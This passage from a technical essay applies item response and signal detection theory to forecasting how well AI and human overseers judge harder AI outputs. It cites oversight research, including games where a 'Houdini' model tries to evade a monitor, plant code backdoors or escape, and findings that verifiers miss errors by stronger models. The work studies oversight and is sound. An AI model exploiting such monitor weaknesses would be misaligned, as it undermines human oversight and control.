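The January note recommends a monotone spline, a flexible curve that never changes direction, for benchmarks with enough tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one to 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and it predicted left-out results better than a straight line in log time on all 12 measures. Difficulty for the AI models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily again. The straight line missed this flat stretch even though it was in the middle of the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for longer tasks to keep to the nearly straight relationship found so far, and suggest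 that difficulty could become unusually flat or steep again. A spline can't predict that either, because the software's extrapolation rule determines its shape past the last known-answer item.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted an item response model to the METR results with four different shapes for the growth of AI ability over time, and all four fitted about equally well. With a straight-line trend, models reach a 125-year horizon around July 2032, with a 95% interval that begins in June 2031. With a quadratic trend, they reach it around December 2029, with an interval that ends in March 2032. Each central forecast is outside the other's interval, as with curves A and B.

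Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, so success on a random task can differ from success on a task of average difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same analysis put the 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for random tasks. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the size of the effect is in dispute. The effect is small in the reviewer's case. If a batch has an average difficulty of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, curve B predicts 28% accuracy across the batch, compared with 26% for an item with a difficulty of exactly 4.

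Errors in task difficulty affected METR's time horizon estimates much more when they all went in one direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, while a systematic error as large as the variation between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

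### When a correct verdict takes several steps

Long outputs give a specific reason to expect a different curve. To reject a flawed analysis for the right reason, a reviewer might have to notice the suspicious passage and then work out that it is wrong. If each step has its own logistic chance of success, and the two are independent once ability is fixed, the chance of completing both is

P = σ(θ − b₁) × σ(θ − b₂)

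When both steps have the same difficulty, this is σ(θ − b)². It is a case of the logistic positive exponent model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima introduced in 2000:

P = [σ(a(θ − b))]^ξ

The exponent ξ can be any positive number. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) interprets it as a measure of how many cognitive steps interact in an item. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary two-parameter model. With an exponent of 2, an overseer whose ability equals b has a 25% chance of success, rather than the 50% it would have in the ordinary model.

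For a reviewer of ability 1 and an item with two equally difficult steps, the chance of success is 50% at a difficulty of about 0.1. It is 90% on an item two units easier and 6% on an item two units harder, where a symmetric curve would give 10%. Three units from the halfway point, the chances are 96% and 1%, where a symmetric curve would give 4% on the harder item. A logistic curve that fits the easier items well will therefore overestimate the chance of success on the harder ones.

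Extrapolation can also overestimate a reviewer's error rate. Suppose a reviewer has a 95.3% chance of getting each step of an analysis right, however long the analysis is. The chance of getting every step right is then 91% with two steps, 87% with three and 62% with ten. If the laboratory has known answers only for analyses of two and three steps, and assumes that each further step lowers the log-odds by as much as the third did, it would forecast 24% for ten steps instead of 62%. Later steps actually lower the log-odds by less than earlier ones, so adding the same amount to b for every step would overstate the difficulty of long analyses.

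The curves for correct and flawed outputs can also have different shapes. To accept a correct analysis, the reviewer must avoid a false alarm at every step, so the chances multiply as above. To reject a flawed one, the reviewer needs to catch only one flaw. With two flaws and an independent 25% chance of noticing each, that happens 44% of the time. Added length therefore makes a correct analysis harder to accept, but could make a flawed one easier to reject if it brings more flaws. This is another reason to fit the two kinds of output separately.

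Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014), in *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, report that Samejima's asymmetric model generally fits real test results better than the two- and three-parameter models. They also simulated vertical scaling, in which test developers put exams for successive school grades on one scale. When the true curves were asymmetric, fitting the standard ones made students' growth appear to slow from grade to grade, although the misfit looked negligible. Vertical scaling has real answers at every grade, but an evaluator who extends a curve past the last known-answer item has none there to correct such a distortion.

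*Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Bolt, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied the model to an information technology certification test that showed the answer options one at a time. Candidates saw different numbers of wrong options before the right one, so the same question could require more or fewer correct rejections. An overseer who checks an analysis line by line is in a similar position.

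However, asymmetry doesn't prove that an item has several steps. Liao, Bolt and Kim show in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement* that the two-parameter model also misfits systematically when harder items draw on a different skill. A panel of fifteen overseers is also too small to estimate an exponent for each item. The evaluator can instead fit the model with the exponent fixed at 1 and then at 2, and report how much the forecasts differ at b*.

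### A bound that needs no formula

The evaluator can sometimes set an upper limit on the overseer's accuracy without assuming a particular curve. If accuracy never rises with difficulty, and the evaluator knows that the new items are all harder than the hardest group of known-answer items, then the overseer's accuracy on the new items can't be higher than on that group. The evaluator has to check separately that accuracy never rises with difficulty.

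If the reviewer judged 41 of 60 items of difficulty 2 correctly, the estimated upper bound is 68%. Allowing for chance in those 60 verdicts, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that accuracy on comparable new items is no higher than 78%. Curves A and B both stay within the bound, and so does a curve that drops to zero immediately after difficulty 2. The data provide no lower bound, so a floor of 0.5 would be the evaluator's assumption.

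The bound is more useful for ruling out a reviewer than for approving one. A laboratory that needs 95% accuracy can already conclude that this reviewer, working alone, isn't good enough for the harder analyses, but one that needs only 60% can't tell from the bound whether the reviewer will reach that level.

The evaluator should choose the hardest group using difficulties estimated from the rest of the panel. Otherwise the bound will tend to be too low, because of the same selection effect that lowered the graders' scores in the study by Cong and colleagues.

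A change in the share of flawed outputs can also push accuracy above the bound. Suppose the hardest known-answer group has equal numbers of correct and flawed outputs, and a reviewer judges 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the flawed ones accurately. Overall accuracy is 65%. On the new items, those rates fall to 85% and 35%, but 90% of the outputs are correct, so overall accuracy rises to 80%. The reviewer exceeds the 65% bound despite being less accurate on both kinds of output. Separate bounds of 90% for correct outputs and 40% for flawed ones would have held.

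### A scaling law for oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) extended a fitted curve in the way this section describes, treating the overseen AI's capability as the source of difficulty. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for malicious behaviour planted in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping.

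Each model received one Elo score as a Guard and another as a Houdini for every game. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the scores of the Guard and the Houdini. This is the one-parameter model in different units, with the Guard's score as ability, the Houdini's score as difficulty, and 400 points equal to 2.3 units of log-odds. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

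The researchers then related skill at each game to general capability, which they measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' responses. Their general curve has three straight pieces. Skill is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises steadily once it can, and levels off when further capability brings no benefit. The researchers dropped either plateau if the data didn't justify the extra parameter.

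The slopes differed a great deal between games. In Debate, judges improved with general capability while debaters' scores stayed about the same, which is encouraging for oversight. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did, because more capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often. They were no better at hiding them. A Guard's win rate therefore combines the Guard's accuracy with the Houdini's failures to write a valid backdoor, so it can't be used as a measure of overseer accuracy.

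Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to forecast nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Adding steps makes the gap at each step smaller and easier to oversee, but every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each both succeed only 49% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general capability, using the best number of steps, the forecast chances of success were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

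None of the experiments involved a gap that large. The 14 models had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, and the forecasts assume that the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau. The criterion for dropping plateaus can't test this assumption, because it applies only to plateaus that appear among the tested models. A Guard that starts out as skilled as a Houdini would win 9% of games after the Houdini gained 400 points of general capability, if the Houdini's skill rose point for point with that capability. The Guard would win 24% if the Houdini's skill levelled off after the first 200 points.

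The forecasts also depend heavily on the floor set by random play. A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games, and Engels and colleagues give this as the reason that Debate's forecast settles near 50%. Their best figure therefore describes a judge who is barely better than chance. The nested forecasts multiply the chances of the separate steps as if they were independent, and the researchers acknowledge that dependencies between steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

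## Checking that accuracy moves in one direction

An upper bound taken from the hardest known-answer items holds only if accuracy never rises with difficulty. People often run this assumption together with two others, although the same data can support one of them and contradict another:

- **Monotonicity in ability:** on every item, a more able overseer is at least as likely to be right as a less able one.
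- **Monotonicity in difficulty:** every overseer's accuracy falls, or at least never rises, as items get harder.
- **Common order:** if one overseer does better on item A than on item B, no other overseer does better on B than on A.

If each item had a single difficulty number and accuracy fell with difficulty on every item, all overseers would share the same ranking of items from most to least accurate. Evaluators usually test monotonicity on averages, by comparing an overseer's accuracy across bands of difficulty. Those averages can fall steadily for every overseer even if individual items rank differently from one overseer to the next. Such differences are tolerable when an evaluator wants a forecast for a large batch, but not when the evaluator needs to know which particular analyses to recheck.

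The logistic models differ in how much they assume:

| Model | Monotonicity in ability | Monotonicity in difficulty | Common order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | Always | Always | Always |
| Two-parameter | If discriminations are positive | Among items with equal discrimination | If all items share one discrimination |
| Three-parameter | If discriminations are positive | Among items with equal discrimination and floor | If all items share one discrimination and one floor |

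An evaluator with a small panel usually ends up using the one-parameter model. Because this model assumes the most, the evaluator has to look for violations in the verdicts rather than in the fitted curves.

### Curves that cross

*Construct Problems with Descriptive IRT* (Wright and Bock, 1996) discusses 100 spelling words to which Bock had fitted the two-parameter model. Spellers of ability 0 found "tontine" and "incredulity" equally hard, but weak spellers (−2) did better on "tontine" and strong spellers (+2) did better on "incredulity".

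The article doesn't give the parameters, but made-up values can reproduce the pattern. Suppose "tontine" has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 0.5, and "incredulity" has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5.

| Ability of the speller | Chance of spelling "tontine" | Chance of spelling "incredulity" |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 15% | 2% |
| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 56% | 90% |

Both curves rise with ability, so monotonicity in ability holds. But "tontine" is easier than the other word for a weak speller, even though it has the higher difficulty number. Any two curves in the two-parameter model cross if their discriminations differ, though the crossing may be at an ability nobody on the panel has.

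Bock reported that the model fitted these words well. The article still treats the crossing as a defect, because a scale has no clear meaning if the order of the words depends on the speller, and because analysts who use the one-parameter model would count unequal discrimination as misfit. An exam board can respond by dropping those words. A laboratory can drop known-answer items too, but it can't drop the unlabelled analyses, because they are the work it needs to oversee. Dropping the known-answer items would then only hide a problem that remains in the unlabelled analyses.

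Crossing can occur because items require different skills, or because an overseer's accuracy depends on who wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that language models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own, and that checking helps less when the checker and solver come from the same model family. A flawed answer by a Qwen model may therefore be harder for another Qwen model to reject than for a Llama model, and the reverse may hold for a flawed answer by a Llama model. A single difficulty number per item can't represent difficulty that depends on the overseer in this way.

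### Items that pull overseers below chance

A floor of 0.5 fits an overseer who guesses when an item is too hard, but not one who is drawn to a wrong answer.

*Variation in Verification* describes a clear case, in which a verifier solves the problem itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If such a verifier always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer. It also accepts half of the wrong answers, assuming its own answer and the wrong answer it is checking are chosen independently and evenly from the two wrong options. If half of all the answers are correct, the verifier is right 25% of the time. With four options the figure is 33%, and with ten it is 44%. The paper uses this mechanism to explain why its verifiers did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems, where some questions had only three options.

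The result is even worse if models are more likely to choose one wrong option than the other. If the author and the verifier both choose it every time, the verifier accepts every wrong answer and its accuracy is zero. Models often give the same wrong answers. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

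Training an author to win human approval can have a similar effect without any shared mistake, because the remaining errors are ones reviewers tend to accept.

Partial knowledge can mislead reviewers in a different way. Suppose a flawed analysis relies on an advanced method. A reviewer who can't follow the method accepts or rejects the analysis with equal probability. One who follows the method but misses the flaw accepts the analysis, and one who also spots the flaw rejects it. Let the probability of following the method be σ(2(θ + 1)), and the probability that a reviewer who follows it spots the flaw be σ(2(θ − 2)).

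| Ability of the reviewer | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| −3 | 49% |
| −1 | 25% |
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 88% |

Accuracy falls from 50% to 8% as reviewers learn enough to be misled, then recovers as they learn enough not to be. For the reviewer of ability 1, a model with a floor of 0.5 would overestimate accuracy by at least 37 points. The evaluator may also miss the dip. If the panel's abilities ranged from 1 to 3, the evaluator would see only the rise, and the item would look like an ordinary hard one with high discrimination.

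The small graders that scored below chance on the hardest fifth of student answers may have graded items like these, although selection explains part of their result.

### Hard questions and strong authors

*Variation in Verification* measured separately how overseers treat correct and wrong answers. Fourteen open-weight models and GPT-4o attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times each. The researchers rated a problem as harder the more often the models failed it. Every model then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem without seeing the right answer. Half of the eight were correct where possible.

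In all three subject areas, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct answers as problems got harder, while their rate of catching wrong answers showed no clear trend.

Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, about two people exchanging coloured balls, GPT-4o rejected the correct answer of 1/3 because it had wrongly calculated 1/5. The researchers used another model to check GPT-4o's mistaken rejections for errors of this kind, and found them in 39.1% of the rejections on hard problems. Faulty solutions are therefore a major cause, but most of the rejections remain unexplained. Comparing answers may also explain why wrong answers were no harder to catch on hard problems. If a question has many possible answers, a verifier with a wrong solution will still usually reject someone else's wrong answer, because the two seldom match.

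Wrong answers were harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every answer-writing model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors weren't simply errors on harder problems. Weak models made more mistakes that were easy to see. For example, in an answer about the sum of two primes, Llama-3.1-8B correctly listed a case in which the sum is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. Stronger models more often made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it. Correct answers by strong models were slightly easier to recognise.

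In the one-parameter model, a fall from 68% to 17% on the same questions is equivalent to adding 2.3 units of difficulty. So an evaluator can't use a single difficulty for each question to predict how often an overseer will catch errors. The evaluator needs one difficulty for the output if it is correct, which depends mostly on the question, and another for the output if it is flawed, which depends heavily on its author. If an older, weaker model wrote the known-answer items, the newer model's errors will look easier to catch than they are.

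The results also bear on whether accuracy rises with the overseer's ability. On problems of medium difficulty, verification performance rose almost linearly with problem-solving ability, but on hard problems the two were barely related. Among mathematics problems that models solved 20–30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged answers about equally well. An evaluator who estimates a single discrimination parameter from mostly medium items would therefore overestimate how much a stronger overseer helps on hard ones.

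The flat trend for wrong answers may not hold for current overseers. The researchers also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict, and both caught more errors on easier problems in all three subject areas. They still caught fewer of the errors made by stronger authors. All the models in the study are now old, and the problems had short, checkable answers, unlike a long data analysis.

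On reasoning problems answered by the strongest author, Qwen2.5-7B caught more errors than the much stronger GPT-4o, though both caught fewer than half. This looks like a violation of monotonicity in ability, but GPT-4o accepted more of the correct answers and was slightly more accurate overall. Qwen2.5-7B may have caught more errors only because it was more inclined to reject answers.

### Changes of threshold that look like changes of ability

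Signal detection theory distinguishes how readily an overseer rejects outputs from how well the overseer can tell good outputs and flawed ones apart. It assumes the overseer forms an impression of how suspicious each output is and rejects any that exceed a threshold. Flawed outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some good outputs seem more suspicious than some flawed ones.

Let H be the share of flawed outputs that the overseer rejects and F the share of correct outputs that it wrongly rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity and the criterion, which locates the threshold, are

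d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

A negative c means that the overseer leans towards rejecting. An overseer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 rejects 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of correct ones. If c moves to −1 while d′ stays at 2, the overseer rejects 98% of flawed outputs and 50% of correct ones. If half the outputs are flawed, accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. In the one-parameter model, this would appear as a loss of 0.6 units of ability, although the overseer can still tell flawed outputs from correct ones as well as before.

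Fitting the model separately to correct and flawed outputs would reveal the shift. In this example, ability on correct outputs falls by 1.7 units and ability on flawed outputs rises by 2.1. Opposite movements like these probably mean that the threshold has changed, whereas a fall in both means that the overseer has become worse at the task or the items have become harder.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) produced a shift of this kind by changing only what accompanied an answer. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements, such as good food within a budget. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and in that case the customer reviews shown always included one that revealed the violation. Some recommendations came alone, while others came with a "procedural trace", an account of the steps the recommending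 model claimed to have taken. For a wrong recommendation, the most elaborate trace included a claim that the recommending model had rechecked the broken requirement.

One might expect such claims to lull an overseer into approving bad work. They did the opposite. These are the pooled results when the reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described:

| Trace | Accuracy | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
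|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| With false claim of rechecking | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The whole drop in accuracy came from overseers rejecting more correct work, some far more than others. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22% to 30%. In about 60% of the mistaken rejections, the overseer wrote that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels removed that complaint and lowered the rejection rates, but the three open-weight models still rejected more correct work as the trace grew. Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so its confidence couldn't have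 served as a warning.

The evidence that sensitivity stayed constant is weaker than it looks in the table. When an overseer catches nearly every error, d′ depends heavily on the correction that keeps z(H) finite. The errors were also easy to find, so Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a trace could make an overseer miss a subtle one. It does show that changing only how an output is presented can change accuracy by ten points. This could distort a difficulty curve, because harder analyses probably come with longer accounts of how the AI did them. If those accounts make the overseer more suspicious, the extra rejections will look like an effect of difficulty.

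Other work finds that the threshold moves easily. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to bias language models' classifications of texts. In the 14 comparisons where rates weren't stuck near 0% or 100%, the threshold moved reliably every time, while sensitivity moved reliably in only three. Changing the order of the answer options moved the threshold by 0.78 on average. For the overseer with d′ = 2, a move that large towards rejection would raise mistaken rejections from 16% to 41%. The threshold therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, which is another reason to recalibrate when the prompt changes.

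The two quantities sometimes change together. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both.

AI overseers also differ in whether they are more likely to accept invalid work or reject valid work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were worse at accepting valid work (21% to 70%) than at rejecting invalid work (79% to 96%). But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a language model that checked 500 mathematics answers wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. An evaluator therefore has to measure the threshold for each overseer and task.

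### People checking AI answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024, *Nature*) reports a study in which participants judged language models' answers to sums, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and text-editing tasks, and could say that they were unsure. The only difficulty ranges in which they seldom mistook a wrong answer for a right one were easy sums and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check.

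People could tell which questions were hard, and the models made more errors on those questions, but people didn't reject answers to them more often. In signal detection terms, they didn't lower their threshold for rejection when errors became more common. The study is now mainly of historical interest. Most participants were not experts, and the models dated from 2020 to 2023, so the models' errors may have been easier or harder to spot than those of current systems.

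Later studies qualify these findings but don't overturn them. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a survey repeated three times, participants reported less trust in AI answers to harder problems, but their confidence was still far too high. On one problem in the last round, 93.8% reported confidence that the answer was correct, but only 47.8% of answers were. Being less confident on hard items is evidently not enough to make people's verdicts on them accurate.

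Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an AI agent that browses the web. A new interface, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster. It made no meaningful difference to accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, an account of the agent's process seems to have encouraged some people to approve wrong answers, whereas in the restaurant experiment it made some models reject right ones, so a laboratory shouldn't use a threshold measured on AI overseers for its human reviewers.

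### Checks on the raw verdicts

Mokken scaling, which Rob Mokken introduced in 1971, tests whether items form an ordered scale without assuming that the curves are logistic. Its basic version requires unidimensionality, local independence and monotonicity in ability. A stricter version also requires that the curves never cross.

The method counts cases in which an overseer gets a harder item right and an easier one wrong. Suppose 15 of 20 overseers judge item A correctly and 8 judge item B correctly. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect 20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 2 overseers to be wrong on A and right on B. The scalability coefficient is

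H = 1 − observed cases / expected cases

(This H is unrelated to the share of flawed outputs rejected.) H is 0.5 with one such overseer, 0 with two, and −0.5 with three. Analysts calculate each item's coefficient by combining the counts over all the pairs that include it, and usually want at least 0.30. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), for example, every questionnaire item had a coefficient between 0.42 and 0.64.

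In the example, a single verdict moves H from acceptable to zero. Combining many pairs helps, but the data for all of them come from the same 20 people. Simulations suggest that Mokken scaling needs 250 to 500 respondents when the items are good and well over 1,000 when they are poor. A high coefficient also doesn't show that the curves never cross.

A more direct check groups overseers by their scores on all the other items, then compares the groups' accuracy on the item being checked. The scores exclude that item because a correct verdict on it would help put an overseer in the top group. If the middle group does better than the top group, the item may mislead well-informed overseers.

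With fifteen overseers in three groups of five, this check produces many false alarms. Suppose four of the middle group are right and only one of the top group. If the two groups were equally accurate and five of these ten overseers were right, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about 10% of the time. Over hundreds of items, dozens could look suspicious by chance. The evaluator can pool similar items, such as all flawed analyses in one band of difficulty, and compare the groups on the pool. Pooling makes the averages steadier but can hide a few traps among many ordinary items.

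To check that accuracy falls as items get harder, the evaluator can rank items by difficulty using half the panel's results, then see whether each overseer in the other half is less accurate on each harder band. To check whether item curves cross, the evaluator can compare the items' difficulty order among weaker overseers with their order among stronger ones. The evaluator should run both checks separately on correct and flawed outputs, because a shift in an overseer's decision threshold raises accuracy on one group and lowers it on the other.

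Some newer methods suit AI, where there are few respondents and many items. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) measures, for each pair of items, how well the best-fitting curve that never falls predicts results on one from results on the other. Items that relate weakly or negatively to most others go to the top of a list for human review. Reviewers can't tell from the score whether the cause is a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or something else.

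Under the one-parameter model, success on any item should go with success on the others. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged questions that broke this rule in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. Even in the best case, about a sixth had no evident flaw. These are false alarms for someone cleaning a benchmark, but someone forecasting oversight should keep them, along with the GPQA Diamond questions that misled stronger models.

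All these checks start from a table of right and wrong verdicts, so the evaluator can't run them on unlabelled items. Using the majority verdict as a substitute answer key would hide the failure that the checks are meant to find. On the flawed analysis with the advanced method, accuracy fell from 49% to 8% as ability rose from −3 to 0. If most of the panel accepted the analysis and the evaluator took "accept" as the right verdict, accuracy would appear to rise from 51% to 92%, and the item would pass as a good one with strong discrimination.

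## When harder items call on different skills

The forecast for harder items can be wrong if they depend on a different skill, even when an overseer's accuracy falls steadily with difficulty on the known-answer items. A reviewer who is excellent at spotting calculation errors may be only fairly good at judging whether a causal argument is sound. If the known-answer analyses contain mostly calculation errors and the unlabelled ones depend mostly on causal arguments, the laboratory has measured the wrong skill.

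### An overseer with two skills

Suppose the known-answer items test only skill 1 and the hard items test only skill 2. We measure each skill in standard deviations from the average overseer, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. If an overseer scores +2 on skill 1, the best guess for their skill 2 is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because someone far above average on one skill is usually less far above average on a related one. If both skills follow a bell curve, the standard deviation around that guess is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

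This overseer now judges a skill-2 item of difficulty 1. The one-skill model still uses an ability of 2, so it forecasts a σ(2 − 1) = 73% chance of a correct judgment. Averaged over the likely values of skill 2, the chance is about 54%. It is 35% if skill 2 is one standard deviation below the best guess, at 0.4, and 73% if skill 2 is one standard deviation above, at 2.0. Only about one in six overseers with this score would do as well as the one-skill model forecasts.

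| Overseer's skill 1 | One-skill forecast | Expected accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 19% | +8 |
| 0 | 27% | 29% | +2 |
| 1 | 50% | 41% | −9 |
| 2 | 73% | 54% | −19 |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | −21 |

The shortfall is largest for the overseers with the highest scores, while weak overseers do better than forecast. Across a panel with the usual spread of ability, the errors cancel and both columns average about 30%. An evaluator who compared only the panel's average accuracy with the forecast would therefore miss these errors.

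Laboratories rarely want the average overseer, though. If a laboratory tests fifteen candidates and keeps the top scorer, that candidate will typically be about 1.7 on skill 1 but only about 1.0 on skill 2. Choosing by score still helps, because 1.0 is well above average, but the laboratory gets only 60% of the advantage it expects.

Research on face identification has found a similar pattern in people. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that choosing team members by screening-test scores improved accuracy on a real-world task only modestly. *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition* reports that performance on one face test carried over at best modestly to another, and that even people with similar overall scores had quite different strengths.

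### Skills that compensate and skills that don't

Multidimensional item response models give each overseer several abilities. In the compensatory form, which *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* uses, strength in one skill offsets weakness in another:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights on the two skills, and d is higher for easier items. If both weights are 0.5 and d = 0, an overseer at +2 on skill 1 and −1 on skill 2 has a σ(1 − 0.5) = 62% chance of answering correctly.

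The conjunctive form requires every skill. *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth* writes it as a product, which for two skills is

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b))

With both discriminations at 1 and b = 0, the same overseer's chance of success in the conjunctive model is 0.88 × 0.27 = 24%. Part of the gap between 62% and 24% exists because succeeding at two things is harder than succeeding at one. An overseer at +0.5 on both skills would also score 62% in the compensatory model, but 39% in the conjunctive model. The remaining drop, from 39% to 24%, is due to the imbalance between the first overseer's skills.

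The two forms also give different forecasts when skill increases. Raising skill 1 from 2 to 4 lifts the compensatory forecast to 82%, but the conjunctive forecast only to 26%. The conjunctive forecast can't exceed 27% however high skill 1 is, because the overseer has only a 27% chance of doing the skill-2 part correctly.

As with analyses of several steps, accepting a correct output probably resembles the conjunctive form, while the overseer can reject a flawed one by catching any one mistake. If an analysis contains one statistical mistake that the overseer has an 88% chance of catching and one coding mistake that they have a 27% chance of catching, they reject it 91% of the time. But if the only flaw is in how the code implements the statistics, the overseer may need both skills to reject the analysis too.

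The evaluator can't tell from verdicts alone which skills the abilities in the compensatory model represent. We could replace the two skills with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The overseer at (2, −1) moves to (0.71, 2.12), and an item with weights (0.5, 0.5) now has weights (0.71, 0). The forecast is still 62%, but the item, which seemed to need two skills equally, now seems to need only one. To give the abilities a fixed meaning, the evaluator has to decide in advance which items depend on which skills.

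### A reading test that measures two things

Liao and colleagues studied what happens when an analyst fits a single ability to items whose skills change with difficulty. Their real data came from a 20-item reading test that about 76,000 US children took in kindergarten or first grade. From easiest to hardest, the items involved naming letters, choosing one letter out of eight, decoding words, and filling in a missing word.

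In a two-skill model, naming letters depended only on one skill, decoding and filling in blanks depended only on the other, and choosing letters drew on both. The skills had a correlation of 0.62, almost the same as in the example above. An item's difficulty was very strongly correlated with its mix of skills (0.92). Yet the largest statistical factor in the children's answers was about four times the size of the next, so an analyst checking for one dominant ability might have concluded that there was one.

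The researchers then fitted the two-parameter model, which assumes a single ability, and used regression to find how that ability depended on the two skills. Among children in the lower half of the scale, the letter skill had a weight of 0.44 and the decoding skill 0.72. In the upper half, the weights were 0.16 and 0.92. A point gained near the bottom of the scale therefore reflected a different mix of the two skills than one gained near the top.

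This also happened in simulated tests. Liao and colleagues simulated 10,000 people answering 40 items, half testing only skill 1 and half only skill 2. They set the correlation between the skills at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, and made the skill-2 items 0, 1 or 2 units harder on average. They ran each combination 30 times.

When the two groups of items were equally hard, the fitted ability weighted the skills equally along the whole scale. When skill-2 items were 2 units harder, the weights changed along the scale, even with a correlation of 0.8 between the skills. In the lower half, skill 1 had a weight of 0.61 and skill 2 had 0.35, and these figures almost exactly reversed in the upper half. A high correlation therefore doesn't stop the scale from measuring a different mix of skills at different levels, but it does reduce the forecast error, because people who are good at one skill are usually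 good at the other. In the overseer example, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 raises expected accuracy from 54% to 64%, closer to the forecast of 73%.

The single-ability model also made systematic errors. It requires the log-odds of success on an item to change linearly with ability. On easy items, success fell faster among the weakest respondents than a linear relationship allows, so the model overestimated their chances. It underestimated the strongest respondents' chances on hard items, where success rose faster than the model allows.

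That last error is in the opposite direction to the overseer's shortfall. In these simulations the hard items had answer keys, so respondents reached the top of the scale largely by being good at skill 2. A laboratory can't score the hard items, so its scale measures skill 1 at every level, and the people at the top are those best at skill 1.

Liao and colleagues tried two more flexible curves, the logistic positive exponent model and a polynomial whose log-odds can curve but never decrease. The polynomial fit the reading test better, but it closed only about a fifth of the log-likelihood gap between the single-ability and two-skill models.

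### When a curved scale is good enough

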